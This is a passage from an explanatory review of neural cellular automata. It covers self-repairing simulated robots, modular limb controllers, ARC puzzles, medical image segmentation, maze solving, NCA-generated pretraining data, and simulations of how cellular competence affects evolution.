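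Removing either of the two position cells made no clear difference. When the researchers removed both, without noise or damage, the controller still balanced the pole for 3,927 steps, less than a third of its normal time.

### Regrowing a body and regaining its movement

An NCA can also build the robot's body. In *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata*, Horibe, Walker and Risi (2021) grew simulated robots from soft cubes called voxels. Two types of voxel act as muscles, one swelling while the other shrinks, and two types are passive, one stiff and one soft. A single rhythm from the simulator drives all the muscles, so the cells don't control the movements, and whether the robot travels depends on how its voxels are arranged.

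The researchers first evolved rules that grew a body from one cell in ten steps, selecting for distance traveled minus a penalty for each voxel. They then cut one side off three of the resulting robots. The original rules could not regrow the missing side, so the researchers evolved a second rule for each robot, solely to restore the shape, and switched to it after the damage. This switch required something other than the cells to detect the damage.

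| Robot | Shape match after regrowth | Movement while damaged | Movement after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biped | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| Tripod | 99% | 4% | 45% |
| Multiped | 91% | 12% | 22% |

Movement is the distance a robot travels as a share of the distance it traveled when intact. The tripod regrew all but one voxel, yet it moved less than half as far as it had before the damage. Horibe and colleagues think the missing voxel had kept the robot from spinning.

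A high shape match is also easier to achieve than it seems, because the score covers all 729 positions in a 9×9×9 grid, and the 386 in the outermost layer are always empty. An empty grid would therefore score at least 53 percent.

In 2022, the team trained a single rule for each robot to both grow and repair it. They used backpropagation and a sample pool, and erased spheres from the robots during training so that the rule learned to repair damage. They then cut three of the seven layers of voxels from each of the six sides in turn. The shape match was at least 97.9 percent in all 18 cases. The tripod regained its full shape and movement every time, and the biped recovered 93 to 103 percent of its movement.

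The multiped regrew to the same shape match, 97.9 percent, after losing its top and after losing its front, but it regained only 25 percent of its movement in the first case, compared with 83 percent in the second. Both regrown bodies had about 15 wrong positions. After the top was removed, these evidently included voxels the robot needed to support itself, because it collapsed partway through the run. The training loss gave a voxel that prevents a collapse the same weight as any other voxel of its type, so training did not push the rule to prioritize it.

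### Working machines in Minecraft

Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues (2021), in *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata*, grew structures in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of cubic blocks. Some blocks have functions, such as pistons, which push their neighbors, and slime blocks, which drag along whatever touches them. The cells grew buildings of up to 3,584 blocks and two machines that moved, a flying machine of 8 blocks and a caterpillar of 137.

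Training compared only block types with a target, so the machines worked because the copies were accurate enough. The rule also did not choose which way parts such as pistons faced. The program, which was outside the collective, turned them all north.

After the researchers cut the caterpillar in half, a rule trained with damage regrew 99 percent of its blocks, compared with 30 percent for a rule trained without it. They did not measure whether the repaired caterpillar could crawl. As with the tripod, a machine with 99 percent of its blocks could work or could lack a vital piston. Sudhakaran and colleagues suggest adding the distance a machine travels to the training loss, which would favor rules that restore the parts needed for movement.

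### Limbs that assemble themselves

Cells can also move a body directly if each one controls a motor. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of systems built from repeated networks, describes modular robots as typically having one network per physical module. These networks can all share the same parameters, like the cells of an NCA, but the body's joints, rather than a grid, determine which networks are neighbors.

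Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies*, dropped six simulated limbs on the ground. Each limb is a cylinder with a motor and a magnet at one end, and every limb runs the same network. At each step the network sets the motor's turning force and controls whether the limb links to a nearby limb or lets go. Its inputs are the limb's own position and motion, the nearest limb it could join, and the height of the ground around it. In an assembled body, each limb also receives the sum of the messages from the limbs attached to its motor end, and sends a message of 32 numbers to the limb whose motor end it is attached to. Linked limbs share a reward for the body's height in one task and for the distance it covers in another.

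The researchers then tested the trained network with other numbers of limbs. For comparison, they trained a central network that took input from all six limbs of a fixed chain and controlled all their motors.

| Task | Six limbs, as in training | Twelve limbs | Fewer limbs | Central network, six limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 17,518 | 19,796 (113%) | 10,839 (62%) | 5,351 |
| Moving forward | 8.71 | 5.47 (63%) | 6.64 (76%) | 2.96 |

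The central network cannot run with a different number of limbs because its number of inputs and outputs is fixed. Even after retraining on four limbs, it scored 7,356 for standing up, less than the shared network scored without retraining. (The paper gives the smaller number of limbs as four in one place and as half of six in another.)

The shared network kept working with twelve limbs but made little use of the extra ones. Twelve limbs could form a tower twice as tall as six, yet the score rose by only 13 percent, and in the other task the extra limbs made the result worse. On new ground, the shared network kept 73 percent of its distance score when the course had hurdles, but only 37 percent when it had gaps. The central network kept 71 percent on the gaps but still scored lower there, at 2.09 compared with the shared network's 3.25.

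Messages helped the limbs stand up, which works well only if they form a single tower. The messages made little difference to moving forward, which many different bodies can do. Pathak and colleagues also ran the shared network on a fixed chain of limbs. This version did better than the central network but worse than the limbs that assembled themselves, so part of the advantage came from the changeable body.

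### One policy for many bodies

Self-assembling limbs can form a body that suits their network. In *One Policy to Control Them All*, Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020) made the task harder by training one network on many fixed bodies at once. They removed different combinations of limbs from simulated two-dimensional walkers, humanoids, hoppers and cheetahs, and kept 20 percent of the resulting bodies for testing.

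They compared messages that travel only toward the torso, only away from it, or first one way and then the other. In the two-way version, each limb *k* computes

$$m_k^{\uparrow} = \pi_1\left(s_k,\ m_{\text{children}}^{\uparrow}\right), \qquad \left(a_k,\ m_k^{\downarrow}\right) = \pi_2\left(m_k^{\uparrow},\ m_{\text{parent}}^{\downarrow}\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is what limb $k$ senses, and $a_k$ is the force it applies. A limb's parent is the next limb toward the torso, and its children are the next limbs outward. All limbs of all bodies share the networks $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A limb acts only during the second pass, when information from the whole body can reach it.

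One-way messages worked to some extent for walkers with four to seven limbs but failed for those with two or three, which have to move differently. A two-limbed walker, for example, can only hop. Two-way messages worked for all of these walkers with one set of parameters and also achieved high rewards on bodies held out for testing. The test bodies, however, only combined familiar limbs in new ways.

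The design has no special module for a leader, but the torso can come to act as one because all upward messages meet there. Another body part can also be the meeting point. A walker scored 3,710 with the left foot as the meeting point and 3,215 with the torso. Each score is the average of four training runs with a spread of about 450 to 580, so the difference may be due to chance. The builder still has to choose the meeting point, and that choice determines each limb's parent and the order of the messages.

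The tests on smaller bodies don't quite show that a robot would keep working after losing a limb. In those tests the limbs were missing from the start, whereas a robot that loses one mid-stride has to recover its balance while its messages suddenly change.

### The cost of having no central controller

A shared rule can run on bodies of different sizes and does not depend on a single controller that could break. But coordination takes several rounds of messages, and it is harder for identical modules to take on different jobs.

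In a walker whose feet are three joints from the torso, a message from one foot needs three hops up and three hops down to reach the other. Huang and colleagues' simulation completes all six hops within one time step. A real robot would have to wait for the hops to finish or act on old messages. The cart-pole grid has a similar delay, needing 50 to 60 steps before each push.

Limbs that share one rule have difficulty doing different jobs for the same reason that a grid without skipped updates or a sense of direction grows only symmetric patterns. If a walker's two legs are in the same state and receive the same message from the torso, they move together and can't alternate. Huang and colleagues avoided this by letting a limb send a separate message to each of its child limbs, which worked better in practice.

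How the modules push on one another also matters. Hartl, Levin and Zöttl (2024), in *Neuroevolution of Decentralized Decision-Making in N-Bead Swimmers*, simulated microscopic swimmers made of 3 to 100 beads in a line, with the same 59-parameter network in every bead. Each bead senses its neighbors' distances, velocities and internal states, and proposes a force. The forces on the whole body must add up to zero because a swimmer has nothing external to push against. In one version, each bead pushes against the next bead, so the forces cancel in pairs. In the other, the program subtracts the average of all proposed forces from each one, which requires information from the entire body.

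The second version swam almost ten times as fast in large bodies, while the first stopped gaining speed as beads were added. An example suggests why. Suppose the front half of the beads propose +1 and the rear half −1. In the second version, every bead receives its full force because the average is zero. In the first, equal proposals from neighbors cancel out, so only the beads at the ends and in the middle receive any force. The second version can therefore contract the whole body at once, while the first swims by sending small waves along it. The speed advantage comes at least partly from mechanics rather than better information. Hartl and colleagues also report that the evolved rules tolerate defects and changes in body shape.

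Designers can assign jobs to cells by position. *BraiNCA* (Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin, 2026) used 256 cells to land a simulated spacecraft. The cells were divided into four zones, one for each engine and one for doing nothing. The program averages the cells' outputs in each zone and uses the averages to choose an action. Every cell receives all eight sensor readings, so three update steps per decision are enough.

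| Layout | Training runs that reached the target score |
|---|---|
| Four quarters of a square | 84.3% |
| Four quarters, with long-range links | 77.4% |
| Zones in a T shape | 88.4% |
| T shape, with long-range links | 85.4% |

Arranging the zones in a T shape, to mirror the positions of the engines, helped a little. Links between distant zones made training less reliable, though similar links had sped up learning when the cells had to form a smiley face. Pio-Lopez and colleagues suspect their simple wiring caused this. They call the design more damage-tolerant in the abstract, but the reported experiments measure how reliably and quickly training succeeds, without damaging any cells.

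Restricting messages to a body's physical connections does not always help either, according to earlier findings cited in *FlyCNS* (2026). The paper's design adds a global coordinator to the limb controllers and limits how much they can communicate, with preferred directions taken from a wiring diagram of a nervous system.

### From simulation to hardware

All the bodies described so far exist only in simulation. Shared rules do run on physical modules, as in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*. Those bricks can recognize their shape but cannot move.

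Mishra, Santra and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Modular Reconfigurable Lunar Robots*, ran learned module controllers in the field on robots that combine wheels with seven-joint limbs. They trained one kind of controller for wheels and another for limbs, rather than a single network for both. This settles the most important difference in roles before the robot is assembled.

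In simulation, the steering controller missed the desired angle by 3.63 degrees on average, and the limbs reached their targets in 84.6 percent of attempts. The wheel controller succeeded 99.6 percent of the time and used 95.4 percent less motor torque than the baseline. The team then tested the controllers, without retraining, on ground resembling the Moon's and in configurations not used in training. The robots drove and steered themselves, and made a first attempt at lining up modules for reassembly. These tests support the claim that the controllers transfer to new bodies on real hardware, but each type of module had its own controller, and no robot lost a module during a run.

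## Using the same cells for puzzles and image analysis

Puzzle collections and medical scans are demanding tests for an NCA because their creators did not design them for local cells. Some of these tasks break down into small steps that a cell can take based on its neighbors. The cells do much worse on tasks that depend on distant parts of the image.

### Puzzles with only a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of colored-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same hidden transformation turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the transformation and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colors.

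One puzzle requires coloring the inside of every closed outline yellow. A cell can't detect whether the outline around it has a gap. An "outside" label could spread inward from the edge of the grid and through any gaps, so that only enclosed cells never receive it. But a cell that hasn't received the label can't determine whether it is enclosed or just far from the edge.

Xu and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, trained a rule from scratch for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples. The input grid is the starting state and the output grid is the target. Each cell has 10 color channels and 20 hidden channels, and the rule has just over 10,000 parameters. The rule runs for 10 steps, and the loss is calculated at every step. When the researchers calculated it only at the final step, grids for easy puzzles often passed through corrupted states and had to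 recover.

Of the 400 puzzles in the public training set, 138 require a change of grid size, and another 90 have test colors that never appear in the examples. The NCA solved 23 of the remaining 172, or 13 percent. In 95 puzzles, the learned rule fit the examples almost perfectly, but the NCA solved only about 12 of those. Many different rules can fit two or three examples, and training can produce any of them.

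The outline puzzle was one of the failures. According to Xu and Miikkulainen, cells often settled on an answer before information from farther away had arrived. The training loss may contribute to this, since it penalizes a cell for every step it waits. The cells did much better on a spiral puzzle, because the next piece of the line depends on what is nearby. A rule trained on small spirals drew an orderly one on a 100-by-100 grid.

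In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) tested the standard design alongside their EngramNCA, whose cells keep some channels private. The standard rule, which would have about 13,000 parameters if it otherwise follows the 2020 design, solved 10.7 percent of 262 puzzles. The best EngramNCA of similar size solved 12.9 percent, and a larger hidden layer raised this to 16.1 percent. In one near miss, the grid reached the exact answer and then settled into a stable state with one wrong cell.

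The researchers report using ARC's public evaluation set. However, 262 is also the number of puzzles in the public training set that keep their grid size, according to Xu and Miikkulainen, so it is worth checking which set the models ran on.

Guichard and colleagues estimate that the electricity for one puzzle costs 0.03 to 0.05 cents, compared with 29 cents for GPT-4.5, a language model that solved 10.3 percent of its puzzles. The costs aren't directly comparable, because a commercial model's price covers more than electricity and GPT-4.5 worked on a different set of puzzles. The NCA estimate also looks low. At the stated 37 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.03 cents would run a 200-watt graphics card for about 15 seconds, whereas Xu and Miikkulainen needed a few minutes per puzzle. Even at ten times the estimate, the NCA would cost far less than GPT-4.5.

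### Where leading AI systems stand on ARC

Language models have since solved almost all of the original puzzles. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent in November 2026. GPT-6.2 also scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games with no stated rules. Scores on the games depend heavily on the test setup. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the setup preserved its internal reasoning between requests.

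Systems that run offline on limited hardware now also score highly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.2 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with a compressed 176-billion-parameter language model on four graphics cards. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

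A fairer comparison for an NCA is a small network also trained from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

| System | Original ARC puzzles tested | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA, Xu and Miikkulainen | 172, same grid size and colors | 13.4% | A few minutes on one graphics card |
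| Standard NCA, Guichard and colleagues | 262, same grid size | 10.7% | 0.03 cents (electricity) |
| Larger EngramNCA, Guichard and colleagues | 262, same grid size | 16.1% | 0.05 cents (electricity) |
| Larger EngramNCA with padded grids | All sizes | 16% | 0.07 cents (electricity) |
| Small transformer, Vakde | Public evaluation set | 44% | About 0.2 cents |
| GPT-6.2, ARC Prize | Leaderboard set | 98.5% | Not given here |

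The transformer can relate any two cells of a grid directly. It also trains on all the puzzles together, so what it learns from one can help with others, while the NCA starts again from random parameters for each puzzle. The gap between 16 and 44 percent therefore can't be attributed to locality alone. Training an NCA on many puzzles first and then adapting it to each one would help separate the effects of locality and shared training.

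### Labeling every pixel of an image

Segmentation means giving every pixel a label, for instance marking which parts of a scan show the liver. This suits a grid of cells, since each cell can label its own pixel. Cells still need information from distant parts of the image, because the left and right kidneys look much alike up close and labeling them correctly depends on which side of the body they are on.

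The medical model by Kalkhof and colleagues, which receives a task vector for the organ to mark, handles long distances across the image by using two grids. The design comes from Med-NCA, an earlier model from the same group. The first NCA runs on a shrunken copy of the image and works out the overall layout. The second runs at a higher resolution and refines the result, using both the image and the first NCA's output. The second NCA is trained only on random patches of the image, which saves a lot of memory.

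Signals cross a smaller copy of a scan in fewer steps. The scans measure 164 by 164 pixels, so a signal needs at least 163 steps to travel from corner to corner. On a copy a quarter as wide, it needs at least 40.

In return, the model is less local. Each coarse cell in this example covers 16 pixels, so it has access to an area that no single cell of the full grid could read. The program also controls when the coarse grid passes its result to the fine one. A faulty coarse cell could cause errors in all the fine cells that depend on it.

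Kalkhof and colleagues compared their model with two general segmentation models, SAM and SAM 2, and with MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images. They report average Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the region a model marks and the correct region.

| Model | Parameters | 15 structures the NCA trained on | 6 structures new to the NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 211,000 | 84.5% | 60.4% |
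| MedSAM | 93.7 million | 75.8% | 73.4% |
| SAM | 93.7 million | 32.5% | 18.1% |
| SAM 2 | 38.9 million | 27.7% | 15.8% |

On familiar structures, the NCA outperformed MedSAM, a network more than 400 times its size, partly because the NCA had trained on scans from the same collection. On new structures, MedSAM was clearly better, especially for the stomach (78.5 percent compared with 49.2) and the bladder (80.3 compared with 49.7).

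Removing the task vector made little difference on familiar structures, where the average was 84.8 percent, about the same as before. The starting position, which the model also receives, is evidently enough to identify a familiar organ. The program treats any slice without a starting position as empty, so the input may already contain part of the answer. The vector helps on new structures, where the average fell to 55.1 percent without it.

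These tests don't measure robustness. The researchers left out scans with severe scaling artifacts and scans in which a structure extended beyond the image, and they did not add noise or damage. To compare the NCA's robustness with that of a standard network, they would need to test both on the same corrupted scans.

### Getting information across the grid faster

Cells that use only their neighbors' states can still solve long-range tasks. They can solve a maze, for example, if the goal holds the number 0 and every other open cell repeatedly sets its number to one more than the lowest among its open neighbors. Each number settles at the cell's distance from the goal, so moving to a lower-numbered neighbor at each step traces a shortest path. But the information has to travel the length of the path, which is at least 58 moves between opposite corners of a 30-by-30 maze.

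In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) trained NCAs on 1,000 mazes of this size and varied what each cell could read.

| What a cell reads | Parameters | Found a path | Found a shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 neighborhood | 50,000 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 5×5 neighborhood | 105,000 | 24.8% | 10.8% |
| Spread-out neighborhood | 150,000 | 74.3% | 64.3% |
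| Row, column and 3×3 box | 280,000 | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Movable reading points with adjustable weights | 256,000 | 98.6% | 94.2% |

The best of the other published networks they list found a shortest path in 85.3 percent of mazes, using 7 million parameters.

The 3×3 grid failed almost completely, partly because of how it was trained. Each run lasted only 18 to 24 steps, and backpropagation covered only one run at a time, even with a sample pool. Training therefore did little to improve how the cells handled signals that take longer. Longer runs might have made the local rule work, but they would have used more memory.

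In the adaptive version, the last in the table, each cell has three sets of nine reading points. At every step, the network uses the current states to compute how far to move each point in two directions and how much weight to give it, which makes 3 × 9 × 3 = 81 numbers per cell. In Sudoku, 81 to 87 percent of the weight fell on the cell's own row, column and box, compared with 26 percent by chance, even though the reading points had no built-in Sudoku rules.

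Sudoku also shows that relying on local signals is less of a limitation on a small grid, since a signal can cross a 9-by-9 board in eight steps. Spitznagel and Keuper used puzzles with at least 55 empty cells, and many of these puzzles have several valid solutions. The 3×3 grid solved 78 percent and the adaptive one 88 percent, with a spread of about 7 points between training runs of the adaptive model. A fixed 9×9 filter with 300,000 parameters solved only 40 percent, and its results varied enormously from run to run. A wider view doesn't help if training can't make good use of it. The adaptive grid took 833 milliseconds per puzzle, about five times as long as the 3×3 grid, and needed nearly four times as much memory in training.

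With movable reading points, each cell still has few inputs but no longer has a fixed neighborhood. A corrupted cell could affect any cell whose reading points land on it in a single step, so results on how corruption spreads through ordinary NCAs may not apply here.

How far attention departs from locality depends on which cells it covers. Two of the EngramNCA versions that Guichard and colleagues tested use local attention, which makes perception more flexible but doesn't let a signal jump across the grid. Attention over the whole grid would give every cell access to the state of the entire collective in one step.

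The same two versions also let one of their networks treat opposite edges of the grid as adjacent. This roughly halves the longest distance a signal has to travel, but it also makes cells on opposite edges of the picture neighbors, which can be misleading in puzzles where the edge matters.

### General computation in a grid

A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. The Game of Life is universal, and a small neural network can implement its rule, so some NCAs are universal in principle. It is much less clear whether training can find a rule that computes reliably with continuous numbers, where small errors can build up.

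In *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata*, Béna, Goodman and colleagues (2025) trained one rule to copy, multiply, transpose and rotate matrices (tables of numbers). Each cell has a state that changes during a run and a list of numbers, its "hardware", that stays fixed. The hardware marks where the inputs are, where the result should appear and which operation to perform. The shared rule contains several update networks, and a cell's hardware determines how much weight each one gets.

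The researchers then used the grid to run a simple digit classifier, which multiplies the 784 pixel values of an image by a 784-by-10 matrix to get a score for each digit. They had trained the rule only on 8-by-8 matrices, so a program outside the grid split the calculation into blocks and added up the results. The classifier's accuracy was 84 percent normally and about 60 percent when the grid did the multiplications. The two versions gave the same answer for about 69 percent of digits.

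A local rule can therefore learn to multiply matrices approximately, but this is far from universal computation. The grid did not control the sequence of operations, and its errors were large enough to change many answers after one round of multiplication. A longer program would need much more accurate results, because each result would feed into the next operation. Béna and colleagues also note this need for stability. Their cells are less uniform than those of a standard NCA, because someone has to lay out the hardware for each task.

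### Automata as training data for language models

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used NCAs to generate training data for language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. Here, the tokens came from 12-by-12 grids whose cells each had one of ten states. The researchers cut each grid into two-by-two patches and gave each of the 10,000 possible patches its own token.

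Every sequence shows successive states of a grid under a new rule with random parameters. The model can't have memorized the rule, so it has to infer it from the earlier states to predict the next patch. The researchers removed the most predictable sequences, those that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size.

The models first trained on 164 million of these tokens, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was mostly 4 to 6 percent lower than that of models that skipped the first stage. They also learned up to 1.6 times as fast. The automaton stage even helped more than an extra stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains on reasoning tests varied. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent with 32 attempts per problem, and accuracy on a mixed set of reasoning tasks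 rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent with four attempts.

Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network between the two stages to find out what carried over. Resetting the attention layers, which relate tokens to earlier ones, did the most harm. This fits their explanation that a model learns from the automata to find and apply a pattern from context. Simpler automata worked better for code in the next stage, and more complex ones for web text.

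The experiment provides no evidence about trained collectives, because its rules were untrained. The networks are a convenient way to produce a huge variety of local rules. The main comparisons don't include random rules in another form, such as lookup tables, so the benefit may not depend on the rules being neural networks. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of text, and the researchers leave open whether the benefit would persist with the trillions of tokens used to train leading models.

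## Simulating how capable cells change the evolution of the whole

Backpropagation traces an error in the finished pattern to the parameters that caused it, but natural selection acts on whole bodies and cannot trace a defect to the genes responsible. If cells correct errors while a body develops, poor genes can still produce a good body. Michael Levin and colleagues have used several simulations to study how this affects the genes and whether a collective of capable cells evolves faster.

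In these simulations, the genotype is the information an embryo inherits and passes on, and the phenotype is the body it has after development. Competence is the cells' ability to improve their own states or positions during development. Genotypic fitness is the score a body would get if its cells did nothing, and phenotypic fitness is its score after they act. Selection depends only on phenotypic fitness.

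### Two genomes, one body

Suppose five numbered cells should form the row 1 2 3 4 5. A row's score is the share of its ten pairs of cells that are in the right order. Genome A produces 2 1 3 4 5, which has one wrong pair and scores 0.9. Genome B produces 3 1 4 2 5, which has three wrong pairs and scores 0.7.

If neighboring cells can swap places when they are in the wrong order, each swap corrects exactly one pair. Genome B therefore needs three swaps, going from 3 1 4 2 5 to 1 3 4 2 5, then 1 3 2 4 5, then 1 2 3 4 5.

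| Swaps allowed | Score of body A | Score of body B | Genomes that give a perfect body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 of 120 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5 of 120 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29 of 120 |

With three swaps, selection can't distinguish the two genomes. B's offspring still inherit 3 1 4 2 5, because the swaps change only the body. Competence also speeds up the search because many more genomes are good enough, as the last column shows.

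### Letting competence evolve

Shreesha and Levin (2023), in *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, used the same design with rows of 50 cells. In each generation of 100 embryos, the 10 with the best bodies reproduced, with recombination and random mutations. They compared "hardwired" embryos, whose cells could not move, with embryos whose cells could make up to 20, 100 or 400 swaps, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

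| Swaps allowed | Generations to a score of 0.97 | Generations to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 250 |
| 20 | 55 | 93 |
| 100 | 26 | 37 |
| 400 | 3 | 5 |

The hardwired population spent most of its time correcting the last few errors, and even 20 swaps removed much of that work. This speed comes largely from the design, since every swap moves the row toward the correct order. A random row of 50 has about 612 of its 1,225 pairs out of order, so 400 swaps do most of the sorting before selection begins.

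The cells' competence limited how much their genes improved. In all three competent populations, genotypic fitness rose for a few generations and then leveled off, while in the hardwired population it kept rising to the maximum.

Competent embryos also took over mixed populations of 200 if there were enough of them at the start. When they made up 30 percent of the initial population, ten swaps each were enough. At 10 percent they needed 75, and at 2.5 percent, or five embryos, even 95 swaps only brought them level with the hardwired embryos.

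Shreesha and Levin then let a single gene set the number of swaps, from 1 to 500. The number started between 1 and 15 and rose to about 470 in the best embryos. Genotypic fitness reached 57 percent around generation 20, then fell to 52 percent and stayed there. By then, an embryo's genotypic fitness no longer correlated with its phenotypic fitness.

The genes had probably stalled well above chance, even though a score of 52 percent sounds nearly random. If 52 percent of pairs were in order, 588 would be wrong, too many for 470 swaps to correct, yet Shreesha and Levin calculate that 364 swaps would be enough. Their figure fits if the published score is $9^x/9$, where *x* is the share of pairs in order, because a score of 0.52 then means that about 70 percent of pairs are in order.

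The researchers propose a ratchet in which competence hides the quality of the genes, so selection can only improve competence further, which hides the genes even more. But any number of swaps above 364 gives the same perfect body, so selection stops favoring more competence beyond that point. The researchers attribute the final level of 470 to random drift of the gene in this range. The design also makes competence easy to evolve, since one gene controls it, whereas sorting the genome requires getting 50 genes right.

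Shreesha and Levin suggest that the ratchet explains why planarian flatworms have disorderly genomes but reliably regenerate a normal body. They also mention that planarians can reproduce by splitting, which contributes to the disorder because mutations in the parent's body pass to the offspring. The simulation is consistent with a ratchet in these worms but can't separate the ratchet's effect from that of splitting.

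### When competence has a price

These results resemble James Mark Baldwin's 1896 proposal that abilities animals first acquire by learning can later become innate. Learning does not change the genes, but it affects which animals survive to pass theirs on. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) explains that learning can make an incomplete set of useful genes viable, which raises the chance that the complete set will appear and spread. In genetic assimilation, a trait that first appeared in response to the environment becomes genetically fixed and no longer needs that trigger.

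Learning can also slow evolution by hiding genetic differences. According to the review of earlier work in *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), Turney showed that the Baldwin effect can speed up or slow down evolution, depending on how stable the environment is. Earlier work had therefore already shown that a helpful ability could reduce selection pressure on genes. Shreesha and Levin added a case in which the ability belongs to cells during development and the animal itself does not learn.

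The first experiments produced the hiding but not the assimilation. The researchers then subtracted from each embryo's fitness a penalty of 0.0001 times its competence, or 0.047 for an embryo with 470 swaps. Bodies still became perfect within 20 generations, but genotypic fitness now kept improving over 3,000 generations, and competence declined until it was redundant. Among embryos with perfect bodies, those with fewer swaps scored slightly higher, and an embryo needed better genes to reach a perfect body with fewer swaps.

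So whether the genes decay or improve depends on the penalty the experimenters chose for correcting the body. Shreesha and Levin acknowledge that nobody has measured the real penalty. Correcting a body may take extra energy, or it may rely on processes that cells have to run anyway.

Hatakeyama (2026), in *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle*, gives a mathematical account of why the cost matters. In the simplest version, *x* is a trait of the body, *y* is its inherited baseline, and $\alpha$ is the value that the environment favors. Fitness is

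$$F = -\frac{s}{2}(x-\alpha)^2 - \frac{c}{2}(x-y)^2$$

where *s* is the strength of selection and *c* is the cost of departing from the baseline. Suppose *x*, *y* and $\alpha$ all start at 0, and $\alpha$ then jumps to 1. The body adjusts at once to $s/(s+c)$, and the genes follow slowly, over a characteristic time of

$$\tau = \frac{s+c}{G\,s\,c}$$

where *G* is the amount of genetic variation. With *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, the body moves to 0.8 and the time is 5/*G*. With *c* = 0.01, the body moves to 0.99 and the time is 101/*G*, about 20 times as long for the same variation. If adjustment costs nothing, the genes never catch up.

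This agrees with the sorting experiments, in which a higher penalty made the genes improve faster. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because Hatakeyama's organisms adjust to a changed environment, while Shreesha and Levin's cells correct inherited errors.

### Evolving an NCA with unreliable cells

The cells in the sorting experiments follow a fixed procedure that always helps. *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the cells' rule also has to evolve. Its NCA is a grid of 8 by 8 cells that should form the Czech flag within 25 steps. Each cell has one channel for each of the flag's three colors and one hidden channel, and it takes the color whose channel has the highest value.

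The genome has two parts. The structural genes are 256 numbers that set every cell's starting state. The functional genes are the 164 or 192 parameters of the update rule, depending on the network type. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts both parts together, and the cells receive no information about their score.

Competence here is the update rate, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The researchers varied this rate and the strength of the random noise added to every cell at each step. At a rate of 0, the body is the starting pattern plus any noise.

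| Noise | Update rate that solved the task fastest | Result with an update rate of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 0 | Fastest |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | Slower |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Slower |
| 0.375 and 0.5 | 0.5 | No solution in 2,000 generations |

Competence therefore sped up evolution only when there was noise to correct, and evolution was never fastest at full competence. Hartl and his co-authors suspect that early, nearly random rules destroy good starting patterns, and that cells do less harm when they act less often.

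The hardwired flags failed at high noise because the task required correction, so their failures are also limited evidence about how well evolution searches. All values stay between −3 and 3, so the right color can start with a lead of at most 6 over the others. Without updates, noise accumulates for 25 steps and can overturn that lead. A rough calculation from the published settings gives about 0.1 wrong cells per flag at a noise level of 0.25, but three or four at 0.375, even from the best possible starting pattern. Each wrong cell subtracts two points, so probably no genome could have passed, and a better search would not have helped.

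A cell averages its own processed state with those of its neighbors, so it can't tell one direction from another. The layout of the flag must therefore come largely from the evolved starting states.

When the update rate could evolve, it mostly went toward 0 at low noise and toward 1 at high noise. A few lineages kept a high rate even without noise, perhaps because of a chance event early on. One of them could hold its flag for at least 25 steps at a noise level of 0.25, although its ancestors had evolved without noise. The flag stayed perfect in some longer runs but quickly broke down in others.

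Hartl and colleagues also measured structural fitness by switching off the cells' updates. In the run they show, structural fitness stayed far below the score of the finished flag but rose slowly, which they interpret as a possible Baldwin effect. The score did not directly penalize competence, but it included 0.25 points for every step at which the whole flag was right, so a flag that still had to assemble itself missed some of those points. This run peaked at 69 points out of a possible 70.25, a shortfall equal to five steps of assembly. As structural fitness rose, the flags also became less able to withstand noise, apparently because better starting patterns had reduced the pressure to keep the cells good at correction.

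Competence made it easier to change the target. Grids that had evolved to make the Czech flag learned other flags in as few as 10 to 20 generations, compared with well over 100 for the first flag from scratch. Earlier evolution would be expected to give them a head start, but grids with high update rates also tended to adapt faster than those with low ones. The advantage of competence also depends on the capacity of the rule. For a 9-by-9 smiley face, competence beat a hardwired pattern only when each cell had at least four copies of part of its network.

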